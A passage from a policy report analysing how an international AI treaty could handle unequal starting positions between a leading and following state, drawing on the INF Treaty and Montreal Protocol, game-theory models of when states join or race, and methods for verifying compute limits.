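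Under the timetable, neither side could keep a large advantage by refusing the last round of cuts. After 29 months, neither could have intermediate-range missiles carrying more than 200 warheads in total, which would have allowed the Soviet Union at most 66 SS-20s. Both countries had to reach this common ceiling seven months before they had to reach zero.

Each country destroyed its missiles while the other's inspectors watched, but it could first remove and keep the nuclear warheads and guidance systems. Crews had to cut some launchers in two at places that were not assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt them back together. American inspectors made more than 400 inspections in the Soviet Union, and Soviet inspectors made more than 230 in the United States. The Soviet Union blew up its last SS-20 in May 1991, on schedule.

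The ban lasted another 28 years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking it with a new missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019), and the treaty lapsed in August 2019 after the United States withdrew. The unequal cuts were finished long before then and do not seem to have caused the collapse.

### Ten extra years and a fund

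The ozone negotiators needed far more countries to join. In 1987, rich countries used most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. But hundreds of millions of people in China and India were likely to buy refrigerators soon, and if those ran on CFCs, they could offset much of what the rich countries achieved by cutting their own use.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year could delay the limits on them for ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs", as long as it stayed below that level (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 5*). The average American was using more than a kilogram at the time. For a country of a billion people, the ceiling was 300,000 tonnes a year, about as much as the whole United States used. The grace period therefore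 let developing countries increase their use before cutting it (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026).

The original 1987 text contained only a general promise to help with money and technology. In 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay for developing countries to convert their factories and equipment. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The Fund has since granted $4.5 billion to 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

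The amended Article 5 ties the developing countries' obligations to this money. A country that cannot comply because the aid is inadequate may notify the Secretariat. The other parties must then consider its case at their next meeting, and they may not begin non-compliance procedures against it until they have decided.

Developed countries stopped nearly all CFC use by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that the Protocol's 198 parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The grace period and the fund only partly explain this result, since the Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and chemical companies found affordable substitutes. Reporting also remains imperfect, as the emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, that countries report still do not match what scientists observe in the atmosphere.

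The parties used staggered deadlines again in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the greenhouse gases that replaced many of the older chemicals. Developed countries must cut HFCs to 15% of their baselines by 2036. China has until 2045 to reach 20%, and India has until 2047 to reach 15%. Almost every party has met its first target, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

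But the Kigali Amendment has a weakness that AI negotiators should avoid. Most developing countries' baselines depend partly on how much HFC they used from 2020 to 2022, and the parties agreed on this rule before those years began, so a country could raise its later limit by using more in those years. Developing countries' production and use began to fall in 2023, just after those years ended, though that could be a coincidence. A treaty that based each state's compute allowance on the chips it would own in 2028 would similarly reward states for buying chips until then.

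The fund also falls short of its estimated need. In November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money. The Protocol's technical panel had put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat called the package adequate, but it covers at most 57% of the panel's estimate. A similar shortfall could be dangerous in an AI treaty that also copied the rule shielding countries from non-compliance procedures when aid is inadequate, because a late payment could give a state an excuse to continue a forbidden training run.

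### What the leader would cut, share and be paid

The simplest of these devices to copy is a larger cut for the state that has more, which any common cap on chips produces automatically. In *Part III* of a report series for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider caps on total data-centre compute as one way to stop any state from getting too far ahead. They think governments could enforce such a cap by tracking the chip supply chain, but they give no figures or timetable. The MIRI draft lets owners keep their chips, so it would not require larger hardware cuts from the leader.

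Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to resist. They call guarantees that preserve the balance of power "a big ask", because the leader would have to give up or share a very large technological advantage. The leader would much rather keep developing AI and promise only that its AI will not threaten other states' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The follower has reason to reject that offer, because it might be too far behind to bargain by the time the leader is close to inventing some unforeseen weapon. It would do better to press for a cap early, while it still has military and economic leverage.

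The leader might accept larger cuts more easily if it could retire its chips but keep the files of its best existing models. The INF Treaty had a similar arrangement, under which the superpowers crushed their missiles but could keep the warheads. The follower would probably object if those models were good enough to speed up research on better algorithms.

Sharing the benefits of AI is a more popular idea, but most proposals leave it vague. Neither O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" nor Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies specifies who would receive what. Plan A would share more in practice, because publishing permitted research would give China access to American algorithms.

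Aarne and Petrie offer the most concrete mechanism. They study AI chips with a built-in security processor that can enforce rules. A leading developer could send its model to another state's chips in a form that nobody there could copy or strip of its safeguards. The recipients could use the model privately, and the developer could not take it back. Chips might also be designed to block a new model until its developer had shared it with the other parties, though Aarne and Petrie say this would be technically difficult without a trusted third party. They think it more likely that states would expect each other to share, perhaps at a reasonable market price.

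The guarantee that nobody can take the model back is important to a follower that gives up its own training in exchange for the leader's medical AI. Without it, the leader could switch off that AI during a trade dispute, and the follower would have given up a capability it controlled for one the leader controls. A Kenyan health ministry would have the same worry and less power to retaliate.

Shared models would also be worth more to Kenya than to China. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones and already make good models, so access to an American model would be weak compensation for accepting a permanent limit. For a country with no frontier developer, that access could be the main reason to join. Drafters would have to decide which models were safe to share, since one that designs drugs might also be able to design poisons.

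Payment for idle hardware is the least developed idea, and none of the main AI drafts appears to set an amount. The Montreal fund's grants over more than three decades total less than 2% of the $280 billion in chips that the leading state in the hypothetical case would have to retire.

It is also unclear who would pay. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries had done most of the damage and could best afford to pay, so it made sense for them to fund poorer ones. In an AI treaty, the United States would be the richest party and would also make the largest cuts. If payments went to the countries making the largest cuts, China would have to compensate American chip owners, and it would have little reason to agree. If the richest countries paid, the United States would bear its own losses and help other countries with theirs, which Congress would probably find hard to accept. Aarne and Petrie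 suggest that the state behind could offer the leader concessions, but they do not say what these might be.

A cheaper solution would be to put the chips to a permitted use. The INF Treaty allowed a country, with 30 days' notice, to convert a missile base to hold missiles that the treaty did not cover. An AI treaty could likewise let a company convert a training centre to run approved models for customers. The owners would then need much less compensation. But the chips would still be there if the treaty broke down, so conversion would do little to reassure the follower.

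### From five to one to parity, in three steps

Suppose the leader and follower agree to finish with 100 units each. The leader goes from 1,000 units to 400, then 200, then 100. The follower stays at 200 during the first step, then goes to 150 and 100. For each step, the table shows what each state would retire, valued at about $31,000 a chip, and how much sooner than the follower the leader could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP if the treaty collapsed after that step.

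| Stage | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader retires | Follower retires | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 200 | 5 to 1 | – | – | 112 hours |
| Step 1 | 400 | 200 | 2 to 1 | $186 billion | Nothing | 70 hours |
| Step 2 | 200 | 150 | 1.33 to 1 | $62 billion | $15.5 billion | 47 hours |
| Step 3 | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 | $31 billion | $15.5 billion | None |

The follower would gain most by stopping after the first step. It would have gone from a fifth of the leader's compute to half without giving up any chips. The leader would already have made two thirds of its total cut, and if it had destroyed the chips, it could not quickly replace them. An American negotiator would probably refuse this schedule unless China did something substantial at the same time.

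Staying at 200 units might itself be a substantial concession by the follower. If it would otherwise have doubled its compute within a year, it would give up 200 units of growth. But if export controls were going to hold it near 200 anyway, it would give up very little. The leader could therefore ask for other concessions during the first step, such as a complete register of the follower's chips, resident inspectors, and an end to chip smuggling and distillation. The follower could do all of this before retiring any hardware.

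The leader could also put its 600 surplus units in sealed storage and destroy them only after the follower had made its first cut. This would protect the leader if the follower stalled, but for a year or so the leader could break the seals and return to 1,000 units, which is what the follower would fear.

After the second step, the leader would have more reason to stop, because it would still have a third more compute than the follower and the last step would eliminate that advantage. A new American president could declare that the treaty had reduced the danger enough. The follower, having made only half its promised cut, might be content to stop too, leaving both countries with more compute than they had agreed was safe.

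Once both states were at 100 units, neither would have further cuts to avoid. The main remaining danger would be hidden chips, which matter more when the common cap is low.

A different schedule would change which state has to trust the other. If each state made a third of its cut at every step, the leader would go to 700, then 400, then 100, and the follower to about 167, then 133, then 100. Neither would do its share long before the other. But the leader would still have three times as much compute as the follower before the last step, and the follower would have to trust it to give up that advantage all at once.

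Smaller steps would help. With thirty equal steps instead of three, the leader would have 130 units before the last step and the follower about 103. Neither could gain much by stopping at that point, or by skipping any single step. But thirty steps would require thirty rounds of inspection, each of which could lead to a dispute. The two states could also follow the INF Treaty and come down to the same level, say 150 units, shortly before the final cut. The leader would then have no lead left to protect at the last step, though it might hesitate over the step before.

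None of these schedules gives the leader a direct replacement for its lead. The leader would get a follower that had stopped growing, inspectors in the follower's data centres, and a lower risk that either country builds something nobody can control. The Soviet Union got a more immediate benefit in 1987, because the missiles aimed at it disappeared. For an American government to see the exchange the same way, it would have to regard Chinese AI development as a similar threat and believe the treaty would stop it.

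### When a late finisher can overtake

Of all the parts of the Montreal Protocol, AI negotiators should be most careful about copying the grace period. A developing country that used CFCs for ten more years did some extra damage to the ozone layer, but it did not gain power over the countries that had already switched to other refrigerants. Finke describes ozone depletion as slow and roughly linear, and AI development as fast and exponential.

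Suppose the leader cut to 100 units immediately while the follower had three years to comply. If the follower doubled its 200 units each year, it would have 1,600 when its limit took effect, sixteen times as many as the leader. The follower could then complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than a day. It would have little reason to retire 1,500 units, and the leader would be unable to make it do so.

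A ceiling during the grace period would reduce this danger, as it did for CFCs, but it should not be set per person. China and India each have about four times as many people as the United States, so a per-person rule would allow each of them about four times as much compute. Even a freeze at 200 units would leave the follower with twice the leader's compute for three years.

Even a short grace period could put the follower ahead instead of ending the race, if it lasted longer than the follower's lag. If the United States stopped training new models and China had an extra year, Chinese developers could make up their lag of four to eight months and then move ahead before the common limit applied to them.

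Even countries with few chips could catch up quickly if they were exempt. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. A ten-year exemption would leave time to build several, one after another. A foreign company could also move its forbidden training run to the exempt country. The Montreal Protocol's phrase "basic domestic needs" was meant to keep exemptions from serving other purposes, but a similar rule would be hard to apply to AI because a data centre can serve customers anywhere.

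The limit on training runs should therefore bind every party from the start. Ten thousand H100s, one unit in the invented example, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, so even a country with very little compute could break a limit set at that level. States with few chips could still have extra time to register them, pass laws and train inspectors, provided outside inspectors could visit in the meantime. Such a delay would also be easier to defend in the US Senate than an exemption like the one developing countries had under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

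A grace period limited to paperwork would be a much smaller inducement than the one in the Montreal Protocol. Developing countries would immediately give up the chance to train large models, and they would expect something in return. The treaty would probably have to compensate them with reliable access to safe models and money for the computers and electricity to run them.

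## When the leader and the follower each gain by joining

Nobody can make the United States or China sign a treaty, so each will sign only if it expects to be better off with the treaty than without it. That expectation depends on how likely each state thinks it is to win the AI race, how much it would value winning, and how likely it thinks the race is to end in catastrophe. Several researchers have put these guesses into game theory models, which analyze mathematically how each side's best choice depends on what the other does. The results are only as reliable as the guesses, but they help to show which guesses matter most and which state would need better terms.

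### The condition for joining

Aarne and Petrie offer the simplest game in their study of rule-enforcing chips. Two states can either cooperate under an agreement or race. Under the agreement, each gets a payoff of 1, which stands for keeping roughly its present position while avoiding the worst risks. Winning the race safely is worth more than 1. Losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe leaves both states with 0. A state gains by joining if:

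value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to value winning at up to 1.5 and to put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. At 1.5 and 10%, two evenly matched states would each expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68, from racing, so both should join. But a leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, and should stay out. The follower, with a 20% chance of winning, would expect only 0.27 and should join.

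Aarne and Petrie write that, given plausible values, even a leader with an 80% chance of winning may gain by joining. At the values in their own example, any leader with more than a 74% chance should refuse, but the 80% leader would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17% or valued victory at less than about 1.39. The table shows how high the risk must be before a leader gains by joining.

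| Value of winning | Leader has a 60% chance | Leader has an 80% chance | Leader has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Any risk | 17% | 30% |
| 2 | 17% | 38% | 47% |
| 4 | 58% | 69% | 74% |

The value a government places on winning matters most. A government content with its country's position would value winning at little more than 1. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a government that wanted as much territory and as many resources as possible might value it at 2 to 10. At a value of 4, a leader with a 60% chance of winning would race even if it thought catastrophe slightly more likely than not.

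Their report also misstates the level of risk above which racing never pays, whatever the odds of winning. It gives this level as 1 divided by the value of winning, but the inequality gives 1 minus that fraction. If winning is worth 1.5, the correct level is 33%, not 67%, so a treaty is easier to reach than the report implies. If winning is worth 4, the correct level is 75%, not 25%, so a treaty is harder to reach.

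In the game, defeat by a rival is worth no more than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If a state valued defeat at 0.4 instead of 0, racing would be worth about 1.15 to the leader and 0.56 to the follower, and both would then demand better terms.

A state that has joined faces the same test whenever it considers cheating, but the relevant odds are now the chance that whoever cheats first goes on to win. Aarne and Petrie expect these odds to stay near 50% if the other side notices quickly, well below the 74% at which cheating would become worthwhile. They assume evenly placed states, though, and a leader that had kept most of its advantage under the treaty would have better odds of winning by cheating.

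### What the follower could offer

The treaty in this game gives both states the same payoff, and the concessions that Aarne and Petrie suggest would shift the payoffs in a reluctant leader's favour. In the example, the leader needs at least 1.08 to join. If the follower gave up 0.1 and the leader gained the same amount, the leader would have 1.1 and the follower 0.9, and both would be better off than in a race. The follower could give up as much as 0.73 before it would prefer to race.

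Concessions can work as long as the treaty creates enough value to share. In the example, keeping the agreement is worth a total of 2 to the two states, while the race is worth a combined 1.35. If each state valued winning at 4, the race would be worth 3.6, and no division of the treaty's benefits could satisfy both. A bargain would then be possible only if they believed catastrophe was at least 50% likely.

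Researchers have mostly considered inducements for states other than the United States. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, mentions a joint research laboratory and access to members' markets. The United States would gain less from these than a country with no advanced AI of its own. But China does have some things the United States wants. It processes most of the world's rare earth metals and could guarantee supplies of them. It could also open its markets further, accept inspections before the United States does, or agree to let the United States keep more computing power.

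Giving the leader a larger share of compute is the most obvious concession, and the riskiest. Suppose it raised the treaty's value to the leader from 1 to 1.2. If the extra chips also gave the leader a 90% chance of winning after a breakout, cheating would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.22. The leader would then gain by joining the treaty, but slightly more by joining and breaking it than by complying.

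Metals and market access don't have this fault, because the follower could cut them off as soon as it discovered a violation. But it could also cut them off during an unrelated dispute, after the leader had given up its advantage. The leader might therefore insist on receiving part of the concession in advance.

Timing also affects the size of the concession. If the American chance of winning fell from 80% to 70%, racing would be worth only 0.95 to the United States, and it would gain by joining even without a concession from China. An American government that expected its lead to shrink could get better terms by negotiating early. China would have a reason to wait, unless it expected a catastrophe or an American victory in the meantime.

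### When the follower is the reluctant one

In the game that Roussel and colleagues published in May 2026, the leader is often willing to pause while the follower is not. Each of two states chooses whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in developing superintelligence, including its compute, research progress and economic strength.
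- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI is how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with how good a safe victory would be. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and how. The more of it there is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

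Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built. A state that pauses stays in the race and avoids this risk, but moves more slowly. If both states pause, the leader is just as likely to win as if both had raced, and it would win without this risk.

There are four possible outcomes. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", each would pause if it were sure that the other would, but would race otherwise. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. The table shows how bad a catastrophe must be for each outcome, where 1 means as bad as a safe victory is good. The values come from the formulas in the paper's appendix, applied to a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty.

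| Leader's chance of winning | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (parity) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| 70% | Below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | – | Above 4.9 |
| 80% | Below 2.9 | – | 2.9 to 3.1 | Above 3.1 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | – | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

When the two states are evenly matched, either could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing while the other paused, so both are strongly tempted to race. When the leader has an 80% chance, racing would raise it only to 95%, which may not be worth a 15% risk of disaster. Racing could raise the follower's chance from 20% to 53%, so a wide gap can make the leader cautious and the follower reckless.

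Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, mistrust can keep two states near parity racing even if they think a catastrophe would be eight times as bad as victory would be good. But a catastrophe doesn't have to be as bad to make a mutual pause possible near parity as it does across a wide gap. These results support a more limited claim than the paper's conclusion that racing dominates near parity. Evenly matched rivals may therefore be the most likely to race out of fear, and also the easiest to stop if each can see what the other is doing.

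The surveys behind the 15% figure vary widely. The median forecast of human extinction is often around 5%, while an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. If the risk were 5% and racing brought the same gain in speed, a follower with a 20% chance of winning would pause only if it thought a catastrophe more than 11 times as bad as victory would be good, instead of about three times. (In the model as written, a lower risk also means cutting fewer corners and gaining less speed. The threshold then rises only to about five.)

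The leader could make a pause more attractive by reducing what the follower would lose if it lost the race. If the winner's advantage fell from 1 to 0.7, the same follower would pause if it thought a catastrophe would be at least about twice as bad as victory would be good. The leader might reduce the advantage by firmly promising to share medical and economic benefits, or by guaranteeing that it would not undermine the follower's nuclear deterrent. Greater technological uncertainty would also help, because states are less tempted to cut corners on safety when doing so may not decide the race.

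The leader is reluctant to join in Aarne and Petrie's game, and the follower is reluctant in this one, because the games model different treaties. Their treaty is worth the same to both states and so takes away the leader's advantage, while this one is a mutual pause that keeps the leader ahead. A common cap on chips is closer to the first treaty, so the United States would ask for compensation. The cap on training runs in MIRI's draft is closer to the mutual pause because it lets the United States keep its larger stock of chips, so China would have the stronger claim to compensation.

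In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe another way restraint could begin unequally. They model two companies whose AI becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of safety research, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The companies race when the danger is low, restraint replaces the race when it is high, and either can happen in between. Under restraint, the leader may pause once it is far enough ahead of safety research, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The two can then advance together at the speed of safety research.

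A treaty could copy this by letting China reach the current American level before both countries stopped. The United States would have to wait while its lead disappeared, and it would need to know when China had reached the limit. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide their newest systems for a while, as companies in both countries can.

### A problem of trust

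Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, and defects only because it fears that the other will. Many people instead describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected. A treaty between players in a prisoner's dilemma would need strong penalties, because each would cheat if it could.

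Katzke and Futerman start from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not try to prove either belief. They argue that anyone who holds both has three reasons to fear racing.

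The first danger is war. If China thought that an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand the stakes, couldn't see the project, or expected to win the race itself. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no Chinese rival to beat. A project of that size is unlikely to stay hidden. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

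The second reason is loss of control. Superintelligence would probably give one country a decisive advantage only if AI improved very suddenly, because otherwise rivals would keep up. That would leave researchers little time to find new ways of controlling the system. The third reason is tyranny at home. The few people in charge of a machine that could defeat foreign armies might also be able to overthrow their own government, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

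Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the state that held back, but that contradicts their definition of a trust dilemma.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that threshold would rise to 50%. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

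If they are right, haggling over unequal terms would be a mistake. A leader that expected 10 from a treaty and 1 from a race should not refuse to sign because the follower was getting a slightly better deal. Both states could accept the same obligation not to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman see no conflict between such a ban and an American lead in other technology, so the treaty could leave much of the existing inequality in place.

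They also describe a case in which a government concerned only with national survival would race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. It will therefore go ahead, unless a treaty reduces the chance of China building it to below 10%. In this example, stricter inspections would do more to win American consent than a larger allowance of chips.

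### Why a government might race anyway

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, shows when the usual pessimistic description is correct. In its model, two identical countries choose between normal and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work in place of people. If either accelerates, both face the extra danger.

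Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20, and that a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. Its expected gain is 30% of the difference between 100 and 20, which is 24. If the expected harm to it from the extra danger is less than 24, each country will accelerate whatever the other does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is more than 24, both can hold back, but only if each trusts the other to do so.

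In a version that unfolds over time, holding back is easier if careful development is profitable in the meantime and the final breakthrough still seems far away. A treaty that let both countries keep earning money from existing AI would help, but waiting until the breakthrough seemed close would make agreement harder. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that accounting for growing catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

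Katzke and Futerman therefore agree with Abraham and colleagues on much of the logic. They differ over how to describe the present situation, which depends on how governments weigh supremacy against catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, gives a simple rule for the level of risk above which the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. That level is 10% if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, and 50% if it would be equally bad.

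The post adds that a leader that is likely to win may not want a mutual pause when the risk is low. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would prefer racing to an equal pause if the risk of catastrophe were below about 6%, given the post's payoffs and a catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good. Even with perfect inspections, it would want either concessions or better evidence that the danger was real before agreeing to pause.

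American leaders often talk as if winning mattered most. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also note that in 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. Speeches are weak evidence of what a government would do if shown convincing proof of danger, but they suggest that an American president might put a high value on victory.

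Others doubt that any agreement could hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024, because a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up, and because breaking out of the treaty would be too easy. The writer Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, says that nuclear deterrence is no guide. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and threaten to retaliate, but it may have no time to respond if a rival secretly builds a superintelligence and keeps it under control.

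This is a serious objection to a treaty that relies on retaliation alone. It is less damaging to a treaty that lets members find a secret project early enough to stop it or restart their own. Ash also argues that restraint would make sense only if the risk of catastrophe were well above 50%. That is right if a catastrophe would be about as bad as victory would be good, but few people would consider extinction only that bad.

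Winning the AI race may also bring less advantage than both sides of this debate assume. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If Fearon is right, Katzke and Futerman's warning about a pre-emptive attack is much weaker, since China would have less to fear from an American victory. But the United States would also have less to gain from winning, so it would give up less by joining a treaty.

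Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, the United States might need to offer China little more than credible restraint of its own. If the Chinese government mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy, it might readily accept a ban on superintelligence but resist a cap on the chips it needs for ordinary work.

### Two governments with different beliefs

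All these calculations treat each country as a single player, and most assume that both players know the payoffs and the odds. But governments could easily disagree about who is ahead, especially when one published comparison puts the American lead at 3% and another at eight months. Suppose the United States and China each thought it had an 80% chance of winning. With Aarne and Petrie's other figures, each would demand at least 1.08 from a treaty, or 2.16 in total, when there is only 2 to divide. They would reach no deal, even though both would have been better off with one.

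Shared tests of each country's models might correct this kind of overconfidence, but they could also remove useful doubt. Roussel and colleagues suspect that states would be more willing to pause if they were less certain how far ahead or behind they were. Finke expects even small changes in the gap between the leading states to affect their incentives to join, so an error in measuring that gap could change what each side is willing to sign.

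Governments may also disagree about the risk. The more a state fears catastrophe, the less it expects to gain from racing, and the more it can concede and still be better off with a treaty. Each state therefore has a reason to hide its fear and exaggerate its chances of winning the race. A Chinese negotiator who admitted being terrified of superintelligence might face demands for more inspections and a smaller share of chips.

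People may not weigh these risks as they do in the models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development. Raising the maximum risk from 0.6 to 0.9 made no significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe option. Their general appetite for risk made no significant difference either. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after a competitor had done so, and their position in the race also affected their choices.

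The players were not governments and were risking their own results, not everyone's survival. Even so, the experiment is a reason to avoid a treaty that leaves one country visibly far behind. Chinese leaders might accept such terms after careful calculation, then abandon them in alarm when an American company announced a better model.

The people who decide whether to join may also gain or lose in ways their country does not. If the United States joined a treaty, a handful of very rich companies would bear the costs, while everyone, including foreigners, would benefit. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party that faces an election every four years may put its short-term interests ahead of the country's long-term ones. A president could agree that a treaty would make the United States safer and still reject it to avoid being blamed for idle data centres.

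Finally, the benefits have to cover the cost of enforcing the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that a treaty can fail even when both states prefer it to a race, if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs either state more than that state gains from the treaty.

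## Checking compliance when the parties differ

How much monitoring a treaty needs depends partly on whether its limits are equal. Under an equal limit on training runs, inspectors can prove a violation by finding a single forbidden run, but a fixed ratio requires exact counts. If the leader is allowed 500 units and the follower 100, inspectors would have to count the chips in both countries and convert different kinds of chip into a common unit. If their counts could be wrong by 5%, the follower might have five units too many, which would hardly worry the leader, but the leader might have 25 too many, a quarter of the follower's allowance. A common cap on total chips also requires counts, but the same percentage error would hide the same number of chips on each side.

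In a two-class treaty, inspectors would look for any forbidden project among the ordinary members and monitor the licensed projects from inside. They would also have to make sure that models did not pass from one class to the other, since a state that received a finished model would not need to train its own.

Even a total ban is harder to check for AI than for chemical weapons, because the chips that could carry out a forbidden run are legal and busy with ordinary work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four questions:

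- Did the declared computing happen as its owner described it?
- Did it comply with the rules?
- Did any known data centre do a large amount of undeclared work?
- Are there large collections of chips that nobody declared?

A violator would exploit whichever question the inspectors answer least well, so a treaty is only as strong as its weakest check.

A lower limit makes the accounting harder. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 0.3% of the hypothetical leader's computing for a year and 1.6% of the follower's. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's limit, would take about three millionths of the leader's and sixteen millionths of the follower's. Nobody can account for a country's computing that precisely, so enforcing a low cap has to rely on approving runs in advance or making large ones impractical. The follower would also want stricter accounting from the leader than it gave in return, because the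 same run takes a smaller share of the leader's computing.

### Which methods are ready

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop. They assumed the violator would be a government willing to spend billions of dollars to deceive the inspectors.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, their owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
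| Inspectors who count the chips in data centres | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite photographs | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data centre | High | Under 2 years |
| Power and network readings compared with approved work | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their own location | High | 2 to 4 years |
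| Re-running part of the declared work | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processors that monitor what a chip does | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

Most of the methods that need the least preparation involve finding and counting chips. New chips are the easiest to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The millions already in use are harder to track, because nobody has kept a central record of them. Scher and Thiergart still think tracking chips from the factory would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

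Physical inspection needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could do some of this work remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes video inspections of data centres as relatively established, and audits of the computing that cloud companies sell as novel.

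Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One approach is for the owner to keep a detailed record of a training run, so that inspectors can repeat small parts of it and check whether the results match. They would need to do this in a data centre that both governments trusted, because the record would contain the owner's most valuable secrets.

Checking limits on the connections between chips would reveal much less. Chips training a large model have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions can work in small groups. Inspectors could therefore confirm, without reading any code, that each group of, say, 128 chips had fast connections inside it and only slow ones to the outside. But the limits might obstruct legitimate work with images or video, and could stop being useful if training methods changed.

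Other methods use equipment in or near the chips. Security features built into a chip could give the clearest view of what it computes, but researchers have repeatedly broken such features. The United States and China would also have little reason to trust monitoring features designed by each other's companies, such as Huawei and Nvidia. Baker and colleagues therefore see advantages in separate devices that both sides have examined. The most precise version might need one device per chip, or ten million for the hypothetical leader and two million for the follower.

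*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, which could be a simpler way to check compliance. The records would provide evidence about declared data centres but would not reveal undeclared ones.

The remaining methods depend on people. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, and a large AI project involves many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But they say it is unclear how reliable these methods are, and there will be fewer witnesses if AI takes over more of the engineering. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other government's permission. Countries with weak agencies might have to rely on the United States and China to watch each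 other.

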